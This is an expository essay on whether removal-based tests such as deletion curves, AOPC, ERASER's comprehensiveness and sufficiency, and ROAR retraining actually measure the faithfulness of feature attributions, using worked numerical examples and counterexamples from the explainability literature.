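# Do removal-based tests measure the faithfulness of feature attributions?

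## Feature attributions and the tests that remove features

A feature attribution is a list of scores for how much each part of an input mattered to one output of a machine-learning model. The parts, or features, may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a review or the columns of a loan application. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write the scores as a vector in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. A model f turns an input x with d features into a number f(x), and an attribution method returns d numbers that divide the credit or blame for f(x) among the features. For images, researchers usually display the scores as a heatmap over the picture.

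Take a classifier that reads film reviews and returns the probability that a review is negative. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, use the phrase "a sometimes tedious film" as their example. Suppose the classifier gives it a 0.90 probability of being negative. An attribution for that verdict, with invented numbers, might look like this:

| a | sometimes | tedious | film |
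|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.10 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

On these scores "tedious" did nearly all the work, and "sometimes" pulled slightly the other way.

In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) sorts attribution methods into families by how they compute their scores. Some methods delete or mask one word at a time and measure how the output changes. Others use gradients, which measure how fast the output would change under a tiny change to each input value. LIME fits a simple model to the large model's behaviour around the input and takes the scores from the simple model. Shapley methods, which come from game theory, average a word's contribution over many combinations of the other words. Researchers have also used attention weights as scores. These are the numbers a language model uses to mix information from different words.

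These methods often give different attributions for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Someone with two conflicting attributions for one prediction needs a way to choose between them.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

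Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, whether or not it is faithful. Later papers commonly take this distinction from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece on explanations of language-processing systems. It describes a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. "Reasoning" is a loose term here, and for the film-review classifier it means the arithmetic that turned four words into 0.90.

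Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasons. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge has a persuasive account of a decision that the model made in some other way. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. In *RISE*, a paper on explaining image classifiers, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) point out that a network may recognise a car partly by the road under it. A heatmap that gave the road high scores would then be faithful to the network, but it would rate poorly when compared with an outline of the car.

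Explanations can also help people work better without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though those words had no connection with how the model reached its output.

Feature attributions cannot be checked against a known right answer. An engineer can print every weight in a network and every intermediate value for a given input, but the printout doesn't show how important each word was. Attribution methods are meant to derive that importance from the weights and values. As Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) note in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, researchers would not need to estimate what was important to the model if they already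 knew. Human annotators cannot supply the answer either, since they mark what would have persuaded them. Sun therefore describes all measures of faithfulness as proxies, each with its own assumptions. For feature attributions, the usual proxy is to remove features and measure the effect.

### Deletion tests

Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heatmap as a set of claims about which parts of the input mattered more than others, and a tester can check these claims. If the word "tedious" strongly influenced the model's prediction, removing it should weaken that prediction. A removal-based test scores an attribution by removing features in the order the attribution ranks them. A deletion test is a removal-based test that leaves the trained model fixed and records how its output changes.

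Write p(x) for the probability that the model gives to the class it predicted for the original input. That class stays the same throughout, even if an altered input would lead the model to predict another one. Rank the n features from the highest score to the lowest, and let $x^{(k)}$ be the input after the tester has replaced the top k. Petsiuk and colleagues plot $p(x^{(k)})$ against the fraction of features removed, k/n. This is the deletion curve. A good attribution should make it drop early, so a small area under the curve counts as a good score. With straight lines between the points, the area is

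$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{p(x^{(k-1)})+p(x^{(k)})}{2}.$$

An older measure looks at the same curve from above. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, divided images into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and overwrote the squares with random values, the most relevant first, until they had replaced 100 of them, or 15.7% of the image. They then averaged the fall in the classifier's score over all the steps and over 5,040 images from each data set. They called the result the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. For one input and L steps it is

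$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left[p(x)-p(x^{(k)})\right],$$

and a higher value is better. Some later authors use the name for a single cut-off. Ju and colleagues define AOPC(k) as the average fall in the predicted class's probability, over N examples, after the tester changes the top k per cent of features in each:

$$\text{AOPC}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[p(x_i)-p(x_i^{(k)})\right].$$

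The film review is short enough to work through by hand. Attribution A is the one above. Attribution B is the same except that two scores are swapped, so "film" gets 0.70 and "tedious" gets 0.05. The tester replaces each removed word with a mask token, a placeholder symbol shown below as a dash. All the probabilities are invented.

| Words replaced | Order A leaves | p(negative) | Order B leaves | p(negative) |
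|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a sometimes tedious film | 0.90 | a sometimes tedious film | 0.90 |
| 1 | a sometimes – film | 0.46 | a sometimes tedious – | 0.88 |
| 2 | a sometimes – – | 0.44 | a sometimes – – | 0.44 |
| 3 | – sometimes – – | 0.42 | – sometimes – – | 0.42 |
| 4 | – – – – | 0.50 | – – – – | 0.50 |

For A, the four strips under the curve have average heights of 0.68, 0.45, 0.43 and 0.46. These sum to 2.02, and each strip is a quarter of the axis wide, so the area is 0.505. The same calculation for B gives 0.61. The drops from the original probability under A are 0, 0.44, 0.46, 0.48 and 0.40, which average to an AOPC of 0.356, compared with 0.272 for B. A does better on both measures, entirely because of the first word removed. Its curve rises at the last step because "sometimes" had been lowering the probability.

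The four placeholders in the bottom row are not a review, but the classifier still returns a number for them, and that number enters both scores. The replacement rule determines what the tester puts in place of a removed feature, and no rule is neutral. Sarpong and Commey list the usual reference values for an absent feature: zeros, the average over the data, a sample from the training data, or something suited to the type of input, such as a blurred image. Petsiuk and colleagues chose a constant grey for deletion because a good classifier could fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Constant values can also mislead the classifier, which may label an oval piece of a photograph as a balloon if the tester reveals it on a plain canvas.

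### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and insertion

For text, the standard measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven language data sets in which annotators had marked the passages that support each answer. They score a set of words R, which may simply be the k words with the highest attributions. Let $x\setminus R$ be the input without those words, and let $x_R$ be those words alone. Then

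$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x)-p(x\setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x)-p(x_R).$$

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model lost confidence without the chosen words. Sufficiency should be low, since the chosen words alone should keep the probability about where it was. In the film review, A's top word gives a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.46 = 0.44. If "tedious" alone gave a probability of 0.95 (also an invented figure), its sufficiency would be −0.05, because the probability would be higher with that one word than with the whole phrase. B's top word, "film", has a comprehensiveness of only 0.02.

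Comprehensiveness for the top k words is one term of the AOPC sum, so AOPC is comprehensiveness averaged over cut-offs. DeYoung and colleagues use this average to compare documents of very different lengths, with cut-offs at the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) applies AOPC versions of both measures to language models, using the top 10 to 50% of words as ranked by LIME and by a Shapley method.

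Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree. If a review calls a film both dull and tedious, either word alone may be enough for the verdict, so "dull" scores well on sufficiency. But it scores poorly on comprehensiveness, because removing it changes little while "tedious" remains. In "not good", the word "not" scores well on comprehensiveness because deleting it reverses the verdict, but poorly on sufficiency because it conveys little of the verdict by itself. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows formally that the two measures can rank the same two explanations of one output in opposite orders.

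Insertion reverses the deletion test. The tester starts from an empty input, adds features in order of their scores and plots the rise in probability, so a larger area under the curve is better. For this test, Petsiuk and colleagues start from a heavily blurred copy of the image, which avoids the sharp edges that caused the balloon problem. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that the first steps of deletion stay close to the original image, while insertion begins far from it, at an arbitrary baseline. The same paper reports that deletion favours attributions that pick out a few regions sharply, while insertion favours more spread-out ones. The same attributions can therefore rank high on one test and low on the other.

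DeYoung and colleagues found that removal scores and plausibility can rank attribution methods differently. They compared attention weights with LIME on film reviews, using the same trained classifier for both. Attention agreed better with the passages that people had marked, at 0.417 against 0.280 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. LIME had the higher comprehensiveness, 0.187 against 0.129, and randomly assigned scores reached 0.058. They take this as a sign that attention may be plausible without being faithful. The claim about plausibility follows from the annotations, but the claim about faithfulness holds only if comprehensiveness measures faithfulness.

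### Retraining tests

A retraining test removes features from both the training and test data, then trains a new model on the altered training data. Hooker and colleagues introduced the standard version, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), so that the tested model would have been trained on altered inputs. They applied it to three collections of photographs.

1. Train a model on the original data, and compute an attribution for every input in both the training set and the test set.
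2. In each input, replace the top t per cent of features with an uninformative value. Hooker and colleagues used the mean of each colour channel.
3. Train a new model of the same design, from random starting weights, on the altered training set, and measure its accuracy on the altered test set.
4. Repeat the training, five times in their experiments, and average the accuracies, because two training runs never give quite the same model.
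5. Do all this at several levels of removal (they used 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%) and plot accuracy against t.

The best score goes to the attribution method whose removals cause the steepest fall in accuracy. For comparison, Hooker and colleagues ran the same procedure with random rankings and with a simple filter that marks edges in an image. Neither depends on the model, so a useful attribution method ought to beat both.

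Deletion tests and retraining tests both produce a falling curve, but they measure different quantities. A deletion test can score a single attribution for a single input. It needs no correct labels because it tracks the model's own prediction, whether right or wrong. A retraining test scores an attribution method over a whole data set, using accuracy against the labels. It measures the accuracy of new models that share the original model's design but not its weights, a limitation that Hooker and colleagues acknowledge.

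### What a good score might mean

We need two more terms to state the problem. Reliance is a trained model's use of a feature. Informativeness is how much a feature reveals about the label in the data, whether or not the model uses it. If every review in a collection ended with a star rating, the rating would be highly informative, but a classifier that had learned to use only adjectives would not rely on it. Samek and colleagues similarly distinguished what made a network respond as it did to one image from which features stand out on average across the training data.

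DeYoung and colleagues consider inputs faithful if the model relied on them most. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general requirement of faithfulness is incompletely specified, and that rival tests fill in the missing details differently. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), most work either defines faithfulness informally, as reflecting the model's actual reasoning, or uses particular tests, such as sufficiency and comprehensiveness, in place of a definition. If a test defines faithfulness, an attribution that scores well is faithful by definition, but under the informal definition a good score is only evidence of faithfulness and could have other causes. For example, an attribution might score well because its top features are informative about the label, or because the method that produced it removes features in much the same way as the test does.

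## The case that removal tests measure faithfulness

The simplest justification for removal-based tests is that they are experiments on the model. If an output depends on a feature, changing the feature should change the output, and anyone who can run the model can check this. Samek et al., Petsiuk et al. and DeYoung et al. all built their measures on this idea. Later researchers mostly accept it but disagree about which model to experiment on. Some keep the trained model unchanged, some train a new model without the removed features, and some train the original model to handle missing features.

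### Deletion as an experiment

A deletion test needs only the model and the input, which Sarpong and Commey count as an advantage of insertion and deletion curves. Most other checks on an attribution need something the tester rarely has. Human annotations can test only plausibility, and a second attribution helps only if the tester already knows that it is faithful.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that calling a feature "important" always involves a comparison. Saying that "tedious" was important to the verdict on a film review means that the verdict would have been different with something else in its place. On this view, a deletion test makes a comparison that the attribution already implied, and the replacement rule specifies what the feature is compared with.

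The experiment also needs a control. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) state in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* that if an attribution has found the important words, masking them should hurt the model's performance more than masking random words. Both altered texts contain the same number of mask tokens, so the number of masked words can't explain a difference between them. In the film review, masking "tedious" cut the probability by 0.44 and masking "film" cut it by 0.02. A mask token may disturb the classifier a little wherever it appears, but that can't account for a gap this large.

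The case for removal tests assumes that the model's response to the altered input reflects the removed feature's role in the original prediction. This is plausible when one word out of four has been removed, but less so near the end of a deletion curve, where the model is scoring an almost empty input. The result can also depend on the order of removal. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that a method may do well when the tester removes the most relevant pixels first and badly when the tester starts with the least relevant.

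### The case for retraining

Hooker and colleagues argue that deletion violates a basic assumption of machine learning, that a model's test inputs resemble its training data. A photograph with half its pixels painted a flat colour is off-distribution, meaning unlike the images the model was trained on. If accuracy falls on such photographs, a deletion test cannot show whether the missing pixels held information the model needed or the model handles strange pictures badly. They also argue that a replacement colour is uninformative only to a model that has learned to treat it that way.

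Their main evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled training photographs, and ResNet-50, then one of the most widely used image classifiers. The network's accuracy was 76.68% on clean images and fell to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels. When they trained new copies of the network on images altered in this way, accuracy reached 63.53%.

The original classifier lost 76 percentage points of accuracy, while classifiers trained on the damaged images lost 13. The remaining tenth of the pixels still held enough information for most of the correct answers, so missing information cannot be the main reason for the original classifier's collapse. Because the pixels were removed at random, the experiment also shows that a deletion curve can fall steeply even when the ranking uses no knowledge of the model. But the 13 points don't measure how much the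 original classifier relied on the lost pixels, because the new networks could learn other cues.

Hooker and colleagues also tried both procedures on artificial data, where they knew which features carried information. Each example had 16 features, and only four of them had any connection with the label. They generated the features x and the label y by

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}, \qquad y = (z > 0).$$

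Here z is the signal, a random number whose sign decides the label. The vector **a** passes the signal to the first four features and is zero for the other 12. The vector **d** spreads η, a second random number unrelated to the label, over all 16 features. The last term adds a little noise.

They fitted a linear model by least squares and removed features in the correct order of importance, in random order, and in reverse order. The reverse order starts with the 12 features that have no connection with the label, so they expected a sound test to rate it worst. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even in this order, as it would for a good ranking. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 of those features, 75% of the 16, had been removed, and then dropped.

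They take this as a clear success for retraining, but the formula allows another reading. The unwanted number η enters the features at about ten times the strength of the signal, so a least-squares model can estimate z better by using the 12 other features to gauge η and subtract it. Such a model relies on features that carry no information about the label by themselves, and its output gets worse when they are removed. A retrained model can learn to cancel η using only the four features that remain. The reverse order is therefore the worst possible ranking of informativeness, but the original model did rely on some of the features at the top of it, and the quick fall without retraining at least partly reflected that reliance.

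### Results on photographs

Hooker and colleagues then ran ROAR on ImageNet and two smaller collections, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). They tested 18 variants of three basic attribution methods: the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided Backprop computes a modified gradient that blocks negative values on their way back through the network.

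All three did worse than a random ranking on every data set and at every level of removal. Removing the pixels they ranked highest harmed the retrained networks less than removing pixels at random. The three methods were also no better than the edge filter, although all of them had seemed to work in a deletion test on the same data.

Averaging the attributions of 15 noisy copies of an image, as SmoothGrad does, did not help by itself, and SmoothGrad still did worse than random. But SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the 15 attributions before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random. Both appeared to remove whole objects from the images, while the other methods removed pixels spread more thinly across the image. Hooker and colleagues left the reason for the two methods' success to future work.

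They also ran the test in reverse, keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest before retraining. This hardly distinguished the methods, which all scored within a narrow range. The researchers concluded that pixels worth keeping are easier to find than pixels whose removal does the most damage.

These experiments date from 2018 and 2019 and cover one design of image classifier. They were influential, and Rong and colleagues list five studies that had adopted ROAR by 2022. But nobody knew which pixels ResNet-50 used, so the three basic methods' poor scores are evidence of unfaithfulness only if ROAR measures faithfulness.

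### What a new model can reveal about the old one

One objection to ROAR is that it measures the accuracy of retrained models, while an attribution explains the original model. Hooker and colleagues reply by considering what each possible result would mean.

If accuracy drops, especially by more than it does under random removal, proponents of these tests conclude that the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model. They therefore count the attribution's good score as deserved, since it identified something the model used. This inference assumes that networks of the same design, trained for the same task on the same photographs, rely on much the same things.

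If accuracy does not drop, they see two possible explanations. The removed inputs may have been useless to the original model, either because they were unrelated to the label or because the model could not exploit the relationship, as when the relationship is curved and the model is linear. In that case, the attribution ranked useless inputs highly, and its low score is right. Alternatively, the inputs may have been redundant, with the same information still available elsewhere in the picture. The low score may then be unfair, since the original model could have been using the copy that the tester removed.

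Proponents address redundancy by looking at the whole curve. As the tester removes more features, the last copy of the information must eventually be removed too, and accuracy should then fall sharply, as it did at 75% removal in the artificial data. A sharp fall shows that a set of interchangeable features existed, but not which of them the original model used.

They make an exception for models that explicitly select their features, for example through a penalty that pushes some weights to zero. The tester knows which inputs such a model ignores and should blank them out before retraining, or the new model might start to use them. An ordinary deep network may also ignore usable inputs, but the tester has no list of which ones to blank out.

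Retraining also requires that the alterations give the new model no new clue to the label. Rong and colleagues describe a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution marks the object, and the tester paints over it. The retrained classifier can learn the label from the painted patch's position, so its accuracy stays high and the good attribution gets a bad score. They report that this kind of leakage is significant for popular attribution methods on real data. Their own test, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), is in effect a deletion test that replaces the removed pixels more carefully, so that the result gives little hint of where they were. They find that skipping retraining then changes the results little and reduces computation by up to 99%.

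Madsen and colleagues reject retraining because it takes a lot of computation, can leak the correct labels, and measures the wrong model. The computation alone is a serious obstacle. Hooker and colleagues, for example, generated 540 altered data sets and trained five networks on each.

In their July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey call retraining "one of the more defensible faithfulness criteria in the literature" because it explicitly controls for the difference between training and test inputs. However, they say it requires a great deal of computation, and they advise against treating any single measure as authoritative. Their planned literature search ended with 2024, so their verdict rests mostly on older work.

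### Training models on masked inputs

Hase and colleagues agree that off-distribution inputs are a problem, but they find the argument for retraining too weak when the test concerns one particular trained model. If the weights are fixed and the tester changes only some features, those changes caused any change in the output. Asking how the model would have responded if the altered input had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

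Hase and colleagues trace the problem to what people expect from an attribution, which is to learn how the model came to treat certain features as evidence. Training teaches a model nothing about inputs unlike any in its data, so its responses to them depend heavily on factors such as its random starting weights and its designers' choices. Suppose someone trains BERT, a language model, to label single words as positive or negative, and then explains its labels by replacing each word with a mask token. Each score compares the model's output for the word with its output for a lone mask token, which it never saw during this training. Something the model never learned from the data therefore affects every score. Hase and colleagues call such explanations socially misaligned, a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, meaning that they convey a different kind of information than people expect.

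Their remedy is to include such inputs in training. Each training batch contains a second copy of every text, with the same label but with words removed at random until only 5, 10, 20 or 50% remain. This lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of 0.7 points across six data sets, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with words missing. It also almost eliminated the differences between rules for replacing removed words. In ordinary models, replacing a word with a vector of zeros could lower accuracy by 10.45 points more than replacing it with a mask token.

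The training also greatly affected the scores of attribution methods. Hase and colleagues compared methods on SNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The Anchors method looks for a small set of words that almost always produces the same prediction. The sufficiency scores below are in percentage points, and lower is better.

| Method | Ordinary model | Model trained with words missing |
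|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 |
| Anchors | 11.93 | 30.96 |

Anchors beat LIME on the ordinary model but lost to it on the one with the new training. Both methods produced new explanations for each model, so some of the change may come from differences in what the two models had learned. Scores were also often worse overall after the new training. Hase and colleagues think good scores come too easily on ordinary models, because unfamiliar altered texts make it easier to find a set of words that sends the model's confidence to 0 or 1.

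Madsen and colleagues extended the idea to any amount of masking. They worked with RoBERTa, a language model pretrained to fill in masked words. Pretraining for such models usually masks only 12 or 15% of the words, while a deletion curve runs from 0 to 100%. Fine-tuning, the later training on a particular task, may also erase what the model learned about the mask token. In every fine-tuning batch, they therefore left half of the texts intact and masked a random proportion of the words, between 0 and 100%, in each of the others.

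They found no loss of accuracy on unmasked texts from any of their 16 data sets, although training took roughly twice as long and some runs of a larger model were unstable on two artificial tasks. They then looked at completely masked texts, which reveal only their length. A sensible model should do at least as well on these as always guessing the most common label. Ordinary fine-tuned models did worse than this baseline, and the models trained on masked texts matched it.

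Training a model on randomly masked texts doesn't guarantee that texts masked in the order of an attribution will be familiar to it, so Madsen and colleagues checked this separately. They recorded the range of the network's internal values on randomly masked texts, then used a statistical test to see whether texts masked in the order of an attribution fell outside it. Only the models with the special training passed consistently. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a pass means the test found no sign of unfamiliar inputs, which doesn't prove there were none. A few data sets failed at 100% masking, which they think happened because the test was based on too few fully masked examples.

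With this preparation, they run a deletion test on the model itself. They mask the top-ranked words, say the top 10%, recompute the attribution for the remaining text, and repeat until every word is masked. They recompute because a word may matter much more once another word with a similar meaning is masked. The score is the area between the resulting accuracy curve and the curve for random masking, and a negative score means the attribution did worse than random.

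Leave-one-out, which masks one word at a time, scored 51.6 on SST2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. Integrated Gradients scored 31.8, the size of the gradient scored 12.2, and the gradient multiplied by the input scored −3.7. Some of the gap arises because leave-one-out and this version of Integrated Gradients separate words that supported the model's prediction from words that opposed it, which the size of a gradient cannot do. Madsen and colleagues also expected methods that mask words to do well on a model that had learned to handle masks. But their test masks words too, so leave-one-out's high score could partly reflect its similarity to the test.

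This approach avoids the main complaints against retraining. The model tested can be the one people use, so no second model is needed. Because the gaps in training are random, their positions carry no information about the label. The approach assumes that training on random gaps makes the test's own gaps familiar to the model, and the statistical check supports this. However, the model must first be trained this way, so the approach cannot be used to check explanations of an ordinary model already in use. Madsen and colleagues also could not show that their training made attributions more faithful than they would otherwise have been, because they consider the test invalid on a model without that training.

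*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, published in August 2026 with Madsen among its authors, moves the masking from fine-tuning to the main training of a language model. The model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and generates text by filling in masked words. It was trained on blocks of text with anything from none to all of the words masked. The authors argue that this training taught it to read the mask token as "no information at this position", and they call the token a trained absence baseline. Ordinary chatbots learn by predicting the next word and have no such token. Masking a word also meets the paper's condition for a valid test, which is that the model's training must have covered the change.

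So far this argument rests on the model's design. The paper proposes four measures of interpretability, but they all assess the concepts the model represents internally, not its attributions to input words. It computes those attributions with Integrated Gradients, along a path from the mask token's vector to the real word's vector. The paper says the model was trained on the states along this path. But the training procedure it describes replaced whole words with whole mask tokens, so the model was trained only on the two ends of the path, not on the blends between them.

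## The objection that the tests confuse use with information

The result of removing a feature depends both on whether the model was using it and on what the remaining features indicate about the label. Defences of removal-based tests assume that the model's use of the feature explains the result. Critics argue that the information in the remaining features can decide it instead, so that a test meant to measure the model's reliance on a feature ends up measuring how informative features are about the label.

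### A true attribution that loses

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that looks for cancer in X-ray images, some of which come from a cancer centre that stamps the time on its pictures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the images show cancer and that each image has two features. Feature x1 is a shadow, which agrees with the label in 90% of the images. Feature x2 is a timestamp, which appears on every cancer image and on no others. The classifier uses only the shadow, so its accuracy is 90%.

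The true attribution gives all the credit to the shadow (x1) and none to the timestamp (x2). A false attribution does the reverse. To score the true attribution with a retraining test, the tester removes the shadow from every image and trains a new classifier. The new classifier learns to use the timestamp, and accuracy rises to 100%. To score the false attribution, the tester removes the timestamp instead. The new classifier can then use only the shadow, and accuracy stays at 90%.

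| Accuracy after removal | Shadow (x1) removed | Timestamp (x2) removed |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining test (new classifier) | 100% | 90% |
| Deletion test (original classifier) | 50% | 90% |

In both rows, lower accuracy means a better score for the attribution used to choose the removed feature. The retraining test therefore scores the false attribution 10 points better than the true one. The deletion test, which replaces a feature with the result of a coin flip, correctly scores the true attribution higher.

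Looking at the whole curve, as Hooker and colleagues advise when inputs are redundant, doesn't help here. Once both features are removed, accuracy is 50% regardless of which was removed first. The curve for the true attribution is 90%, 100%, 50%, and the curve for the false attribution is 90%, 90%, 50%, which is still lower.

The original classifier plays no further part in the test once the attribution has determined which features to remove. A classifier that used only the timestamp would produce the same retraining results. An auditor who chose between the two attributions by this test would conclude that the classifier relied on the timestamp, whether or not it did. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) makes a similar distinction, saying that ROAR concerns which variables matter to a model's accuracy rather than to any specific prediction.

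Zhou and colleagues give a milder version of the counterexample, in which x1 and x2 support equally good models. The original model uses x1. When x1 is removed, the retrained model uses x2 instead, and accuracy doesn't change. The tester then wrongly rejects the attribution to x1.

How much this matters in practice depends on how often trained networks leave useful features unused. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) point out that machine-learning theory doesn't guarantee that a trained model will use every relevant feature in proportion to its value. Zhou and colleagues also describe a real case of features that can substitute for each other. Earlier researchers had built a set of dog and bird pictures in which the background matched the label perfectly, and had taken the background to be the correct attribution. When Zhou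 and colleagues trained a model on those pictures, it reached high accuracy from the animal alone, from the background alone, and from both together. High accuracy on the background therefore didn't show that the model used only the background.

### Masking what the model ignores

Hooker and colleagues' rule is to blank out, before retraining, any input the model is known to ignore. Following this rule would settle the example. If the tester first blanks out every timestamp, removing the shadow leaves the new classifier with nothing to use, and its accuracy falls to 50%. Removing the timestamp leaves accuracy at 90%, so the true attribution scores higher on the test.

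But Hooker and colleagues meant the rule for models that explicitly select their features. With an ordinary deep network, the tester must first find out that the classifier ignores the timestamp, which is the kind of thing an attribution is supposed to reveal. The tester could add and erase timestamps on many images and check whether the output changes, but that would be a deletion test. A trustworthy result would already answer the question, so the tester wouldn't need to retrain. But if the edited images are too strange for the result to count, the tester has no grounds for blanking out the timestamp.

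Masking also treats reliance as all or nothing. A classifier that gave the timestamp 1% of the weight would still be using it, so the timestamp would have to stay in the data, and the new classifier could rely on it completely.

### Deletion when two features are copies

The deletion test worked in the first example because changing the shadow changed the original classifier's output. The test is harder to apply when one feature determines the value of another. Suppose the shadow and the timestamp agree in every image, and the classifier still uses only the shadow. To remove x1, the tester has to put some value in its place.

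One option is to replace x1 with a value sampled from its distribution given x2. This keeps every image realistic, but because x2 determines x1, the sampled value is always the one x1 already had. The output therefore never changes, and the only feature the classifier uses looks useless.

The tester could instead sample x1 independently of x2. Half of the altered images then have a shadow without a timestamp or a timestamp without a shadow, and the output changes in exactly those images. This gives the right answer, but only by using inputs that were absent from the training data. A second classifier that used only the timestamp, and a third that averaged the two features, would agree with the first on every training image. The three differ only on mismatched images, where training did not constrain their outputs. Hase and colleagues object to attributions that depend on such untrained responses.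 Yet anyone who wants to know which of the two features a classifier uses has to test it on mismatched images, because all three classifiers give the same outputs on the others.

A third approach changes both features together. In *GANMEX*, Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021) train an image generator to turn an input into the closest realistic example of another class. Attribution methods then use that example as their reference point. If a deletion test replaced features this way, a cancer image would lose both its shadow and its timestamp. The new image would be realistic and the model's output would change, but the tester couldn't tell which removal was responsible.

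Training the model on masked inputs, as Madsen and colleagues do, removes the unfamiliarity but not the ambiguity. Consider a model that has learned this rule:

$$g(x_1,x_2)=\begin{cases}x_1 & \text{if } x_1 \text{ is visible}\\ x_2 & \text{if only } x_2 \text{ is visible}\\ 1/2 & \text{if both are masked}\end{cases}$$

On an intact input, this model uses only x1. But in training it also sees examples with x1 masked, which it can get right only by reading x2. When the tester masks x1, the model falls back on x2, which has the same value, so the output doesn't change. Masking x2 alone doesn't change it either. Recomputing the attribution after each step, as Madsen and colleagues do, can't distinguish the two masking orders, because in both the output changes only once both features are masked.

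The test can still distinguish this pair of features from features that carry no signal, but it can't show which of the two the model used on the intact input. A model can learn such a rule without anyone designing it, although the example doesn't show how often real models do.

*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2024) describes a related test called EVAL-X, which trains a separate stand-in model on images in which each pixel has a 50% chance of being masked, then measures that model's accuracy. EVAL-X has the same weakness, because the stand-in can learto fall back on substitutes. It also has a second weakness, because the stand-in is a different model from the one that the attribution explains.

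### Two features, either of which is enough

The OR function, which outputs 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, is another obstacle to deletion, as Zhou and colleagues point out. Suppose both inputs are 1. Setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1, so whichever feature the tester removes first looks useless. The output drops to 0 only when the tester removes the other feature too.

Better replacement values can't fix this, because the failure comes from removing features one at a time and crediting each with the change that follows its removal. It can occur even when the model uses both features, the features are unrelated, and every altered input appears in the training data because all four combinations of 0 and 1 do.

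Adding an irrelevant feature x3 shows the effect on scores. Each curve below starts at 1, and a smaller area is better.

| Order of removal | Output after 1, 2 and 3 removals | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.83 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.83 |

The best order scores best, so the curve reflects that x1 and x2 matter as a pair. But the second attribution, which correctly ranks x1 first, scores no better than the third, which ranks the irrelevant feature first. Insertion has the opposite problem. Starting from two zeros, the first feature added raises the output to 1 and the second appears to contribute nothing.

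### Masks that reveal the class

The counterexamples so far are artificial. Rong and colleagues looked for a failure of retraining tests in real photographs, namely the leak through the shape of the removed region. Let C be the class of an image, M the mask that records which pixels the tester removed, and x′ the altered image. The mutual information I(a;b) measures how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. Rong and colleagues split the information on which the retrained model can draw into three parts:

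$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

The first term on the right is the information the remaining pixel values give about the class, which they think the test should measure. The second is the information the mask gives by itself. The third is the information the mask would still add for someone who already had the altered image. If the tester paints every removed pixel the same colour, the mask is visible in the image, so the third term is about zero and doesn't offset the second.

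To measure the leak, they trained a network on only the masks for images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The masks were black-and-white patterns with no pixel values from the photographs. With masks from a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs. A retrained model could therefore do nearly as well as usual by learning from the pattern of removed pixels.

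Their repair estimates each missing pixel as a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four that share an edge with it and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. It also adds a little random noise to hide the pattern. They then ranked eight attribution methods twice, once removing the most relevant pixels first and once removing the least relevant first, and compared the two rankings.

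| Rank correlation between two versions of the test | Fixed colour | Estimated from neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, both with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
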